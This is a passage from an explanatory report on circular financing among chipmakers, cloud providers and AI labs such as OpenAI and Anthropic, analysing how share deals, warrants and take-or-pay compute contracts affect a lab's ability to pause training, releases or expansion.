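# Circular financing between chipmakers, cloud providers and frontier AI labs, and what it does to a lab's ability to pause

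## How money circulates between chipmakers, cloud providers and AI labs

In circular financing, a supplier funds or backs a customer that buys the supplier's products. In the artificial intelligence (AI) industry, the suppliers are chipmakers, chiefly Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, and cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The customers are frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable AI models. A supplier may buy shares in a lab, lend to it, or promise to cover the lab's rent if the lab cannot pay, and part of the money comes back to the supplier as sales.

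*Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), a post for the International Monetary Fund, reported on 14 such deals since 2023. Together they involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. Financial regulators watch these ties because they fear a crash. The ties also matter for AI safety, because a lab that decides its next model is too dangerous to build or sell may have signed contracts that require it to keep paying, or that release its backers' funding only if it keeps growing.

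### What each party sells and needs

Nvidia and AMD design graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that labs use to train and run many of their models. Broadcom helps companies such as Google design their own chips. Outside factories make the chips, and a chipmaker has to book their output long before its customers pay. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, reviewed the filings of seven large technology companies and found that Nvidia had $279 billion of supply and capacity commitments around mid-2026. A company with commitments that large needs customers who order years ahead.

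Cloud providers buy the chips, house them in data centers and rent them out. The biggest providers, often called hyperscalers, have other businesses to support them. AI clouds, which are newer companies such as CoreWeave and Nscale, mainly rent out AI chips. Cloud providers also commit early. Microsoft had $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to the same filings. Cloud providers need tenants on long contracts, partly because developers and suppliers borrow against those contracts to pay for construction.

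A lab sells subscriptions to its chatbots and metered access to its models. It needs computing capacity to train new models and to run finished ones for customers. Its computing bill exceeds its revenue mostly because it pays to train a model before it can sell access to it, and each generation has tended to need far more computing than the last. Suppose a lab spent $1 billion training a model last year and earns $3 billion from it this year, after the cost of serving customers. The model has earned three times what it cost to train, but if the successor now in training costs $5 billion, the lab is $2 billion short this year and has to find investors or lenders. Data centers also take a long time to build, so the lab must reserve capacity for customers it does not have yet.

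If that lab had no long contracts and stopped training, its $2 billion deficit would become a $3 billion surplus, at least until rivals with better models drew its customers away. A pause would therefore save money in the short run, but long contracts remove much of that saving.

Companies state the largest reservations in gigawatts because the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nvidia puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI data center at about $50 billion to $60 billion, so ten gigawatts would cost $500 billion to $600 billion. Spread evenly over five years, one gigawatt costs $10 billion to $12 billion a year before electricity, interest or any profit for the provider. The true yearly figure is probably somewhat lower because the buildings outlast the chips. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* puts the whole industry's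 possible investment need at 3.6% of GDP every year through 2032.

### One loop in round numbers

Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 for new shares in a lab. The lab signs a five-year contract to rent computing capacity from a cloud provider at $4 a year, or $20 in all. The cloud provider can then borrow $10 because it has that contract, and it spends the $10 on the chipmaker's chips.

| Party | Revenue | Asset | Obligation |
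|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | $10, when it delivers the chips | $10 of shares in the lab | None, unless it also guarantees the lab's rent |
| Cloud provider | $4 a year for five years | $10 of chips, losing $2 of book value a year | A $10 loan, and the duty to supply the capacity |
| Lab | None from the deal | $10 of cash, which the rent uses up | $20 of rent over five years |

The chipmaker now has as much cash as it started with, less what the chips cost to make. If making them cost $3, it has in effect exchanged $3 worth of manufacturing for shares it carries at $10, and it has reported $10 of sales. The cash it got back came from a lender on the first day. The lab still holds the chipmaker's original money and will pay it to the cloud provider over two and a half years.

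The lab's $20 may not show up as debt. Under US accounting rules, a company leaves a lease off its balance sheet until the lease starts, and it may never record a contract for computing services as a liability. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, counted more than $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at seven large technology companies. That total excludes the labs' own commitments.

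Midway through the third year, the invented lab has spent the chipmaker's $10 and still owes $10 of rent, which must come from customers or new investment. If neither covers it, the cloud provider is left with half-worn chips and what it still owes on its loan. The chipmaker keeps the sale it has already booked, but its shares in the lab lose value just as it loses its next order. Lenders call this wrong-way risk, meaning that a backer's exposure grows, or its stake loses value, just when the customer gets into trouble. Vamvakidis and Wu describe the same chain, in which stress at a company that receives such investment lowers revenue forecasts and investment valuations, weakening the debt that depends on them.

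Their totals also suggest that the invented lab is better off than most real recipients. Equity covers half of the invented lab's rent, whereas in the 14 deals it came to about 21 cents per dollar of promised revenue. Including debt raises the figure to 68 cents, but borrowers have to repay it.

### What the term covers, and how it differs from a sham sale

The Federal Reserve described circular financing in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, which 樊 (2026) summarized for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *美联储重磅报告*. According to the Fed, GPU makers often guarantee a residual value for GPUs used as loan collateral, which helps AI computing companies and developers of large language models buy them. Hyperscalers and GPU designers often take equity in the deals as well, and the Fed calls the resulting dynamic "circular financing."

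The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, describes circular financing somewhat more broadly. According to Quartz (2026), the BIS description covers deals that mix equity, debt and supplier contracts, such as when a chipmaker or hyperscaler takes a stake in a lab that then commits to long-term purchases. This suits the question of pausing better than a definition that requires a guarantee, because a stake and a purchase commitment can by themselves give a lab strong reasons to keep growing. An older term, vendor financing, covers only the credit, equity or guarantees that a seller provides to help a customer pay for the seller's goods. Makers of aircraft and telephone equipment have offered it for decades.

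In the loop above, the cloud provider installs the chips and the lab uses them to serve paying customers, so none of this amounts to fraud. In a sham sale, the parties pass money around to report revenue, and nobody much wants the product. Around 2001, the telecom carriers Qwest and Global Crossing sold each other rights to fiber-optic capacity and booked revenue on the swaps; Qwest later had to restate its accounts. Accounting rules also limit how much a supplier can inflate its reported sales by paying its buyers. If a chipmaker sold $10 of chips directly to a lab and overpaid for the lab's shares by $2, US rules would treat the $2 as a discount, and the chipmaker would report $8 of sales.

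A useful test of demand is whether the lab would have bought as much, from the same supplier and at the same price, if an unrelated investor had provided the money. Outsiders can rarely tell, even when the companies' accounts are accurate. The European Central Bank wrote in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing "is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". The BIS found that companies often disclose the terms of these deals poorly, and saw a risk that they pledge the same asset as collateral more than once.

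### Four forms a tie can take

Some suppliers release money or stock in portions, called tranches, as the customer grows. The contract sets vesting milestones, such as a gigawatt deployed, and each one releases another tranche. Either side can receive the shares. Under a 2025 plan, Nvidia was to buy OpenAI shares in stages as each gigawatt was deployed, whereas AMD gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy AMD shares at a fixed price close to zero. A lab that stops adding capacity forgoes the remaining tranches without breaking any promise.

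When a cloud provider invests in an AI lab, the lab often commits to spending money on the provider's services. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, both hold stakes in Anthropic and supply its computing. Part of such an investment can be cloud credits, which the lab can spend only on the investor's cloud. The lab's spending commitment usually continues after the investment has run out.

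Under a guarantee, the supplier promises a landlord or lender that it will pay if the lab does not, so no cash moves at first. Under a residual value guarantee, it promises to make up the shortfall if a leased asset is worth less than a set amount when the lease ends, whether or not the tenant has defaulted. Either promise lets a developer borrow on the supplier's credit instead of the lab's. Lichtenberg quotes the Fed's observation that strong companies can give such support "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets". Meta, for example, has guaranteed the value of buildings on its Louisiana campus but recorded no liability, because it judges that it will probably never have to pay. Whether a pause triggers a guarantee depends on the terms. If the guarantee pays out only on insolvency or missed rent, a lab that stops training but keeps paying does not trigger it.

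With supplier credit, the supplier lends to the lab, lets it pay later, or buys the equipment and leases it out. This puts the supplier's own money at risk from the start. As a creditor, the supplier may be able to demand early repayment or take the equipment back, which an ordinary shareholder cannot do.

These forms overlap in practice. One supplier can own shares in a lab, guarantee its rent and sell it chips on credit, each under a separate contract with its own conditions.

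### Take-or-pay, and three ways to stop

Many contracts for computing capacity contain a take-or-pay commitment, a promise to pay for the capacity whether or not the buyer uses it. The natural gas trade uses the same kind of commitment, because producers and pipeline companies would not build without a certain buyer. Data center providers have the same problem, since they spend most of the money before any rent arrives. If the invented lab's contract is take-or-pay, the lab pays $4 for a year in which every chip sits idle, the same as for a year at full use. It can put the chips to other work, sublet them if the contract allows, or ask the provider for better terms.

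The cost of stopping then depends on what the lab stops. Suppose that after two years the lab has $2 of the chipmaker's money left and owes $12 in rent over the next three years. The chipmaker has also promised a second $10 once the lab opens another site.

In a training pause, the lab stops training more capable models but keeps selling existing ones. It still owes the $12, and it can switch its training chips to serving customers if there is enough demand. It can still collect the second $10 if it opens the new site. It gradually loses customers as rivals release better models.

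A release pause, in which the lab withholds or withdraws models from customers, strains its cash more. If the lab holds back only a new model, it loses the sales it had hoped for. If it withdraws the models it already sells, revenue stops at once while the rent continues, and $2 in the bank covers six months. Lenders' rights and guarantees become relevant at that point. A cloud provider that resells the lab's models also loses income.

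In an expansion halt, the lab stops adding computing capacity, though it may go on training and selling with what it has. It still owes the same $12, and it never receives the second $10, because that payment depended on a new site. Whether the halt saves anything depends on what the lab has already signed for. If it has a take-or-pay contract on the second site, it owes that rent as well. In the short run, this is the worst of the three for the chipmaker, because it booked its revenue from the first site long ago and its future sales depend on the next one.

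A long enough training pause can turn into an expansion halt, since a lab that trains nothing new has less use for new data centers. But the two have different consequences under the contracts, and a lab could in principle pause training while keeping every promise to its suppliers. An assessment of any deal therefore needs to identify which kind of stopping it makes expensive and for whom, whether the lab, the cloud provider with chips to keep in use, the chipmaker with next year's output to sell, or the lender.

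## How to read share deals tied to gigawatts: Nvidia and AMD

Nvidia's plan to buy OpenAI shares in stages and the warrant AMD gave OpenAI both date from autumn 2025. Both measured progress in gigawatts, but OpenAI would lose different things under each if construction halted. Nvidia never signed its plan in the form it announced.

### Five questions for the contract

Someone who wants to know what such a deal would cost a lab that stops needs to answer five questions.

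1. Is it signed? In a letter of intent or a memorandum of understanding, companies describe a deal they hope to make, usually without binding themselves to it. "Up to" and "intends to" are warning signs. A company listed in the United States generally has to report an important binding contract within four business days on a Form 8-K, under the heading "Entry into a Material Definitive Agreement".
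2. What releases each tranche? The milestone may be chips ordered, chips delivered or chips running in a building with power, and many months can separate these. The supplier may add other conditions, such as a target for its own share price.
3. Who controls the milestone? A lab can decide to order chips, but it cannot make a factory ship them or a utility connect the site.
4. By what date must the lab reach it? If the contract has no deadline, a pause only postpones the money.
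5. What lapses if the lab misses it? The lab may lose one tranche, every later tranche, or even shares it has already earned.

The answer to the last question also depends on what the lab would have given in return. If the deal falls through, a lab that was going to sell its own shares for cash still has them to sell, while a lab that was going to receive a supplier's shares for nothing loses their full value.

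### Nvidia's letter of intent

On September 22, Nvidia (2025) announced a letter of intent with OpenAI to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed". It expected the first gigawatt to be deployed in the second half of 2026, using its new Vera Rubin chips. According to Outlook Business' *Nvidia to Invest $30Bn in OpenAI, Previous $100Bn Partnership Plan Scrapped*, Nvidia was to pay $10 billion on signing and the rest as OpenAI completed each gigawatt.

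Suppose the companies had signed on those terms and agreed to spread the remaining $90 billion evenly, at $9 billion a gigawatt. If OpenAI had then stopped after the first gigawatt, it would have received $19 billion and gone without $81 billion. It would also have avoided building nine more gigawatts, which would have cost $450 billion to $540 billion at Nvidia's own estimate of $50 billion to $60 billion each. Nvidia's money would have covered less than a fifth of that, so OpenAI would have needed other backers for the rest.

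Losing the $81 billion would not have made OpenAI poorer either, at least if Nvidia was paying a fair price, because OpenAI would not have issued the shares that the money was meant to buy and could have offered them to somebody else. It would have lost a very large and willing buyer, which could have done serious harm if the halt had frightened other investors, but very little if they were still eager to buy.

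OpenAI would not have controlled the milestone alone. At the time, it got its Nvidia chips mostly through cloud providers such as Microsoft and Oracle, so a gigawatt counted as deployed only after other companies had bought equipment and finished buildings. The date also depended on Nvidia's deliveries. According to the second of two editions of Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to US regulators, the company was short of some supplies and began production shipments of Vera Rubin systems only in its third fiscal quarter, which began in late July 2026. A late first gigawatt in 2026 would therefore have been weak evidence that OpenAI was holding back.

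None of this became binding. In its November 2025 quarterly report, quoted by Wccftech, Nvidia told investors there was "no assurance that we will enter into definitive agreements" with OpenAI. In December, Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, confirmed that the two companies still had no definitive agreement (Fortune, 2025). She also said that Nvidia's forecast of roughly $500 billion in demand for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems over 2025 and 2026 excluded the next part of the OpenAI deal. A supplier that has left a deal out of its forecast has less to explain to shareholders if the customer slows down.

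By late January the talks had broken down, and people inside Nvidia had raised concerns about the deal, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says* (2026). On February 1, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that the $100 billion "was never a commitment" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says*, 2026). He said OpenAI had invited Nvidia to invest up to that amount and Nvidia would consider each funding round separately.

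Huang was right about the legal position, which Nvidia had disclosed in November. But for four months, anyone adding up OpenAI's funding from headlines would have counted $100 billion that OpenAI had no right to demand. A pause in that period could have made a later agreement less likely, but it could not have cost OpenAI any money owed under the letter.

### What Nvidia bought instead

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Nvidia's part was $30 billion, enough for about 3.6% of OpenAI before any further investors joined. The round closed in March. Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that, a few days after the announcement, Huang said a $100 billion investment was "probably not in the cards" because OpenAI planned to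 go public and this might be Nvidia's last chance to invest.

Nvidia seems to have stopped tying its investment to deployment. Il Sole 24 Ore, the Italian business daily, described the new deal as a direct equity investment without the tranches that had depended on growth in computing demand. OpenAI announced new Nvidia capacity on the same day, with 3 gigawatts for inference (running finished models for customers) and 2 gigawatts for training, but did not make the investment conditional on either. Capacity's *OpenAI secures $110bn funding round led by Amazon, Nvidia & Softbank* (2026) did report conditions on Amazon's investment in the same round, with $15 billion up front and $35 billion later if OpenAI met them.

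Nvidia's accounts don't show exactly how much of the $30 billion OpenAI had received. The earlier edition of Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) reports that the company put $18.6 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds in the quarter that ended on April 26, 2026. Even if all of that went to OpenAI, at least $11.4 billion was still unpaid. Nvidia also listed $27 billion of investments it had promised but not yet made, "subject to certain contingencies". By late July the promised amount was $25 billion, divided among AI model makers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies, and Nvidia expected to pay $18 billion of it by the end of January 2027. It did not name the recipients or describe the contingencies.

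So Nvidia was paying at least part of the $30 billion in installments. An installment may depend only on a date or a regulator's approval. Unless one of Nvidia's contingencies is a deployment target, OpenAI would lose none of the $30 billion by halting expansion or pausing training.

Cash that isn't tied to milestones can make a pause easier to afford, but only until the lab commits it elsewhere. OpenAI planned to put much of its new capital into Nvidia hardware, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Méndez in *Nvidia $30 Billion OpenAI Investment to Replace Larger Long-Term Deal*. At $10 billion to $12 billion a year for each gigawatt, before electricity and interest, Nvidia's $30 billion would cover the 5 gigawatts OpenAI announced for six or seven months. The money still circulates, but the cost of a pause now depends on OpenAI's hardware contracts, and probably not on the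 share purchase.

### AMD's warrant for OpenAI

AMD and OpenAI did sign a deal, and AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025) includes most of the text of the warrant that AMD issued to OpenAI on October 5, 2025. The warrant lets OpenAI buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, or $1.6 million for all of them. Those shares equaled almost a tenth of AMD's outstanding stock, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI signs AMD deal for 6GW of AI GPUs*. The two companies wrote that they meant the warrant as "an incentive for OpenAI to make substantial purchases" and agreed to treat it for tax purposes as a discount on the chips.

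OpenAI must meet several conditions before it can receive any AMD shares. The first tranche vests after AMD delivers 1 gigawatt of its MI450 chips, and the full amount vests only if purchases reach 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, rising to $600 for the last tranche. After a tranche vests, OpenAI must still meet technical and commercial conditions before it can exercise the warrant, that is, swap it for shares. In its announcement, AMD described these conditions as milestones OpenAI must reach to make large AMD deployments possible. AMD blacked out the vesting schedule and the list of exercise conditions in the published text, so outsiders know the first and last steps of the schedule but not the ones between.

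OpenAI has more control over these milestones than it would have had under Nvidia's letter. Later gigawatts count when OpenAI, an affiliate or an authorized third party buys the chips. Authorized third parties presumably include cloud providers that buy chips to rent to OpenAI. OpenAI can therefore earn shares on chips that another company pays for upfront, while OpenAI pays rent over several years. But OpenAI does not control AMD's deliveries, and it has only some influence over AMD's share price.

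The deadline is 5 p.m. Eastern time on October 5, 2030. AMD then cancels any unvested shares and any vested shares that OpenAI cannot yet exercise. OpenAI does not lose shares it has fully earned, because the warrant is exercised automatically for those. The same rules apply earlier if AMD ends the supply agreement for cause, which would presumably include a serious breach by OpenAI.

The consequences of a halt therefore depend on its timing. OpenAI committed to buy only the first gigawatt. Backing out of that purchase would break the contract and might give AMD grounds to cancel the whole unearned part of the warrant. AMD published the warrant but not the supply agreement, so the agreement's definition of cause is unknown. Once OpenAI has bought the first gigawatt, it can decline to buy a second without breaking the purchase commitment that AMD disclosed, and the unearned shares remain available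 until 2030.

### What the warrant pays at $200 and at $600

A warrant is worth the number of shares its holder can take, multiplied by the gap between the market price and the exercise price:

payoff = shares × (market price − $0.01)

OpenAI can exercise the warrant without cash by giving up a few of the shares. It then receives Y × (A − B) / A shares, where Y is the number it is exercising, A is the market price and B is the one-cent exercise price. With AMD at $200, OpenAI would give up 8,000 shares to exercise all 160 million this way.

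Multiplying 160 million shares by the market price gives $32 billion at $200 and $96 billion at $600. The $32 billion figure is misleading because the last tranche does not vest until AMD's share price reaches $600. A fairer estimate requires a vesting schedule. AMD has not published one, so the table below uses an invented one, with six equal tranches of 26.7 million shares, one for each gigawatt, and price targets of $100, $200, $300, $400, $500 and $600. The table also assumes that AMD's share price never rises above the level shown and that OpenAI meets all the other conditions.

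| What OpenAI buys | Payoff with AMD at $200 | Payoff with AMD at $600 |
|---|---|---|
| All six gigawatts | $10.7 billion | $96 billion |
| Only the first gigawatt | $5.3 billion | $16 billion |
| Forgone by stopping after the first | $5.3 billion | $80 billion |

The $600 column does not depend much on the invented schedule. If the first tranche were 10 million shares instead of 26.7 million, OpenAI would forgo $90 billion by stopping, and if it were 40 million, $72 billion. The $200 column is much less reliable. Stopping would cost nothing at that price if AMD had set every target after the first above $200, but about $21 billion if it had set every target except the last at or below $200. If AMD's share price touched $600 and then fell back to $200, and touching a target once is enough, OpenAI could have all 160 million shares, worth $32 billion, and would forgo about $27 billion by stopping.

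These sums are large relative to OpenAI's revenue, which was about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025, according to media reports cited in ARY News' *AMD signs AI chip-supply deal with OpenAI*. A single assumed tranche would be worth more than that with AMD at $200 a share. The sums are smaller relative to the cost of earning them. If an AMD gigawatt costs about as much as an Nvidia one, the five remaining gigawatts would cost $250 billion to $300 billion. The forgone shares would be worth about 2% of that with AMD at $200, and 27% to 32% at $600.

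The warrant therefore works like a rebate that grows with AMD's share price. Even at $600 a share, OpenAI would spend more than $50 billion to earn $16 billion, so the rebate wouldn't justify buying a gigawatt the lab has no use for. But it can change the decision when the lab is nearly undecided about whether to build. If safety concerns made OpenAI value the next gigawatt at 80% of its cost, it would buy with a 30% rebate but not with a 2% one. The incentive to expand is strongest in a boom, when AMD's shares are high and rivals are probably expanding too.

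OpenAI can also raise money from the shares quickly, because the warrant lets it sell them on the market soon after receiving them. At $600 a share, a tranche would pay for a gigawatt's computing for about 16 to 19 months, at the yearly cost used above. At $200 a share, it would pay for about half a year. A lab that is short of cash may care more about money it can raise this year than about rent it will owe in 2031, so the rebate could sway it more than you would expect from the percentages.

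### When a delay becomes a loss

If OpenAI halts expansion for a few months and then resumes, it may lose no shares at all. Whether it does depends on how much time it has to spare before October 2030:

spare months = months left until the deadline − (gigawatts still to buy × months needed for each)

Suppose AMD delivers the first gigawatt at the end of 2026 and OpenAI buys another every eight months. The other five gigawatts take 40 of the 45 months left before the deadline, so OpenAI has about five months to spare. It loses nothing if it halts for four months. If it halts for six, the sixth gigawatt comes a few weeks too late and OpenAI loses the last tranche, worth $16 billion at an AMD share price of $600. After a year's halt, OpenAI still loses only that tranche, because it can buy the fifth gigawatt in August 2030. After a 15-month halt, it loses two tranches. If OpenAI instead bought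 a gigawatt every six months, it could halt for 15 months and still collect everything. However, AMD's unpublished schedule may contain earlier deadlines, which would reduce the spare time.

OpenAI could also make up lost time by buying faster after a pause, if AMD had the chips. That would make pausing less expensive, but it would also give a lab a financial reason to hurry afterward, perhaps before it had fully dealt with whatever made it stop.

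A halt can also cost OpenAI money by lowering AMD's share price, well before any deadline. The table holds the price fixed, but AMD's shares would probably fall if one of its biggest customers stopped buying. If they fell from $600 to $400, the tranche OpenAI had already earned would drop from $16 billion to $10.7 billion, and its total loss from stopping would rise from $80 billion to $85.3 billion. A lower price also makes AMD less likely to reach the later targets by 2030. OpenAI can limit its losses by selling its earned shares before it announces a halt, although securities law may forbid trading on that knowledge.

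The published terms contain no provision that suspends the deadlines while a lab pauses for safety reasons. AMD and OpenAI can amend or waive any term if both agree in writing, so they could add an extension later. But OpenAI would then be asking for it just after AMD had lost a stream of orders.

### AMD's share price, and a second warrant for Meta

Investors welcomed the OpenAI deal even though it could increase AMD's share count by almost a tenth. *AMD Pays a High Price for Blockbuster OpenAI Deal* (finanzen.at, 2025) reports that the stock "rocketed higher" on the day of the announcement. It closed up nearly a quarter, at a little over $200. If AMD issues all 160 million shares, its value has to rise by about 10% for existing shareholders to break even, and investors evidently thought the orders were worth more than that. At the closing price, the shares still had to almost triple to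 reach the $600 target, so the $96 billion payoff was an optimistic case, far above what the warrant was worth that day.

The gain also shows how much AMD's shareholders were counting on purchases that OpenAI had mostly not promised to make. If OpenAI stopped after the first gigawatt, AMD could lose much of that gain. The loss would be partly offset because AMD would never issue most of the shares. AMD would not have had that protection if it had granted the shares outright at signing.

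In February 2026 AMD gave Meta a nearly identical warrant for up to 160 million shares. According to AMD's filing, as reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, the first tranche vests after AMD ships 1 gigawatt of chips and the warrant vests fully at 6 gigawatts, with share-price targets rising to $600. Together, the two warrants could give the two customers 320 million shares, close to a fifth of AMD's stock at the time of the first deal. Meta pays for its data centers largely from advertising, so it has less need than OpenAI to sell the shares for cash.

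The two warrants affect each other through AMD's share price, because purchases by either Meta or OpenAI help AMD reach targets that both need. If OpenAI alone paused for a year, Meta's orders might support the share price and preserve the value of what OpenAI had already earned. An industry-wide pause would probably lower AMD's share price and reduce the value of both companies' warrants. Labs that pause together still have an advantage over a lab that pauses alone, since none of them loses customers to the others, but AMD's warrants do not add to that advantage.

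Suppliers sometimes also hold warrants on their customers' shares. Nvidia received warrants from public companies in mid-2026 that it valued at $824 million. The supplier then loses if the customer's share price falls, so a reader needs to know who holds a warrant and whose shares it covers to tell which company it rewards for growth.

### Announced sums and binding ones

Most of the amounts in headlines about these deals are maximums. The table compares the main announcements with the binding commitments the companies had made.

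| Deal | Announced | Binding | What the rest depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's letter of intent with OpenAI, September 2025 | Up to $100 billion, at least 10 gigawatts | Nothing | A final contract, then each gigawatt deployed |
| AMD's deal with OpenAI, October 2025 | 6 gigawatts, up to 160 million shares | OpenAI buys 1 gigawatt; AMD issues shares if OpenAI earns them | OpenAI's later purchases, AMD's share price and other conditions |
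| Nvidia's share purchase in OpenAI, early 2026 | $30 billion | $30 billion, partly unpaid in April | Contingencies that Nvidia has not described |
| Nvidia's financing platforms, August 2026 | More than $500 billion of other companies' capital | No final agreements | Decisions by the companies providing the capital |

The last row comes from Nvidia's July quarterly report, where the company warned that its memorandums of understanding with large capital providers might not lead to definitive agreements. Even just before companies sign, the reported amount can differ widely from the final one. In July 2026, the press reported that Nvidia would guarantee as much as $250 billion for a data center site in Ohio, but the contract it signed in August capped the amount at $105 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

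An estimate of what a pause would cost should start from the binding column. In October 2025, OpenAI was committed to buying one gigawatt's worth of hardware from AMD, so an estimate based on all six gigawatts would have overstated its obligation sixfold. The announced sums still have some effect, because data center developers may begin work on sites and investors may value the lab in the expectation that the later gigawatts will follow. A halt would disappoint them and might well make the lab's next funding round harder, but they could not sue the lab for purchases it never promised.

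Announced sums can also make a lab seem less free to pause than it is. In February 2026, news came out that Nvidia had cut its plan for OpenAI from $100 billion to $30 billion. The $100 billion would have arrived only as OpenAI grew, while the $30 billion apparently came without that condition. A lab that wants to keep the option of stopping could reasonably prefer the smaller sum, even though it looks like less support.

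### Chips bought and models trained

AMD's milestones are based on the gigawatts of chips bought by OpenAI and buyers acting on its behalf, while those in Nvidia's letter were based on gigawatts deployed. Neither company published a milestone that depended on training or releasing a new model. OpenAI could stop all training of more capable models, keep buying AMD chips to serve its customers, and in principle still earn every share.

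In practice, OpenAI would need enough customers to use the chips. It assigned 2 of its 5 newly announced Nvidia gigawatts, or 40%, to training. If it planned to use AMD's chips in the same proportion, a training pause would leave 2.4 of the 6 gigawatts without their original use. Running those 2.4 gigawatts would cost about $24 billion to $29 billion a year, and the AMD shares OpenAI would receive for buying them would bring a one-time gain of about $38 billion at $600 a share. That might cover a pause of about a year, while the extra chips served a growing number of customers or stood idle. At $200 a share, the gain would fall far short of a year's costs, and OpenAI would do better not to buy those gigawatts. The training pause would then become a partial halt to expansion, and OpenAI would lose the last tranches of shares.

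A release pause does not interrupt vesting either, as long as the lab keeps buying chips, but a lab that has withdrawn its products has little money to buy them with. OpenAI could sell any AMD shares it had already earned to pay rent while its models were off the market. Selling the first tranche at $200 a share would raise $5.3 billion.

An expansion halt, by contrast, stops the count of gigawatts purchased. With AMD's shares at $600 and the equal tranches assumed above, OpenAI would give up five-sixths of the warrant if it permanently stopped buying after the first gigawatt, even if it kept training new models on the chips it already had.

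## How to read cloud investments that return as cloud spending: Microsoft, Amazon and Google

By January 2025, Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic, for a total of more than $20 billion. That month the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published a staff report on the three partnerships, a year after ordering the companies to hand over information about them. Its staff found that the deals required the labs to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services.

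The investors also gained powers that suppliers don't usually have over customers. According to a passage quoted in Investing.com's *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025), the cloud providers had "certain consultation, control, and exclusivity rights", which varied by deal. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said such partnerships could "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of things they need to build AI.

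The staff were studying competition, but required spending also affects a lab's ability to pause. If a lab raises $1 billion and has to spend $800 million of it on the investor's cloud, it has only $200 million left for salaries, other suppliers and a reserve for bad months. The sums have since grown much larger, and by November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to spend about $660 billion with Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

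### Microsoft's and Amazon's deals with OpenAI

Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2025. Part of the early funding came as credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A credit costs the investor less than its face value. If Microsoft spends $6 to supply computing that it sells for $10, a $10 credit costs it $6. During a pause, a credit is worth less to the lab than cash, because the lab can't use it to pay staff or other cloud providers.

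After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, then worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, so OpenAI became freer to use other clouds while owing Microsoft far more. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which describes a tracker of computing contracts, lists no cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's commitments. OpenAI has not made a public filing of its own, so outsiders don't know how much of the $250 billion it would owe if it stopped buying.

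In February 2026, Amazon promised OpenAI $15 billion up front and another $35 billion if certain conditions were met, which the companies did not spell out. The press had reported that the conditions might include a stock market listing or achieving artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work. If a listing is one of the conditions, a release pause could cost OpenAI the $35 billion, because it is hard to sell shares in a company that has just withdrawn its products.

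OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in November 2025, and added $100 billion over eight years when Amazon invested in it. The $138 billion total is consistent with AIStockWire's count, in which OpenAI and Anthropic together have promised Amazon $248 billion, including $110 billion from Anthropic.

### Why the ratio alone misleads

The ratio of what OpenAI promises to spend to what the investor puts in doesn't measure how hard it would be for OpenAI to pause, though it is the obvious way to compare these deals. Microsoft's ratio is about 19 to 1. Amazon's has three correct values, depending on what is counted: about 9 to 1 with only the money paid up front, less than 3 to 1 with all $50 billion, and 2 to 1 with all $50 billion but without the older AWS contract.

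One problem is timing, because investors usually pay early while the lab pays over many years. Anthropic's $110 billion commitment to Amazon runs for ten years. If the payments are spread evenly and discounted at 10% a year, the commitment is worth about $68 billion today. Microsoft's ratio also compares money it invested over six years with spending that is mostly still to come.

Conditional money can distort the ratio further, since an investor's "up to $25 billion" may turn out to be $5 billion.

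The ratio also leaves out what each side gets for its money. The investor receives shares, and the lab receives computing it would have had to buy from someone. The cloud provider has to buy chips and electricity to supply it. According to Amazon (2026), AWS made $17.8 billion of operating profit on $46.0 billion of sales in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of about 39%. At that margin, Anthropic's $110 billion would bring Amazon about $43 billion of operating profit over ten years. AI contracts may well earn less, because Amazon has to buy so much new equipment for them.

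To assess a lab's ability to pause, it is more useful to estimate how much investment the lab would lose by stopping and how much it would still have to spend. Anthropic's filings make both estimates possible.

### What Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to put into Anthropic

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, before first selling shares to the public. In a Form S-1, a company describes its business and risks to prospective US shareholders. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits, including several of its financing contracts, and amended the filing several times in November.

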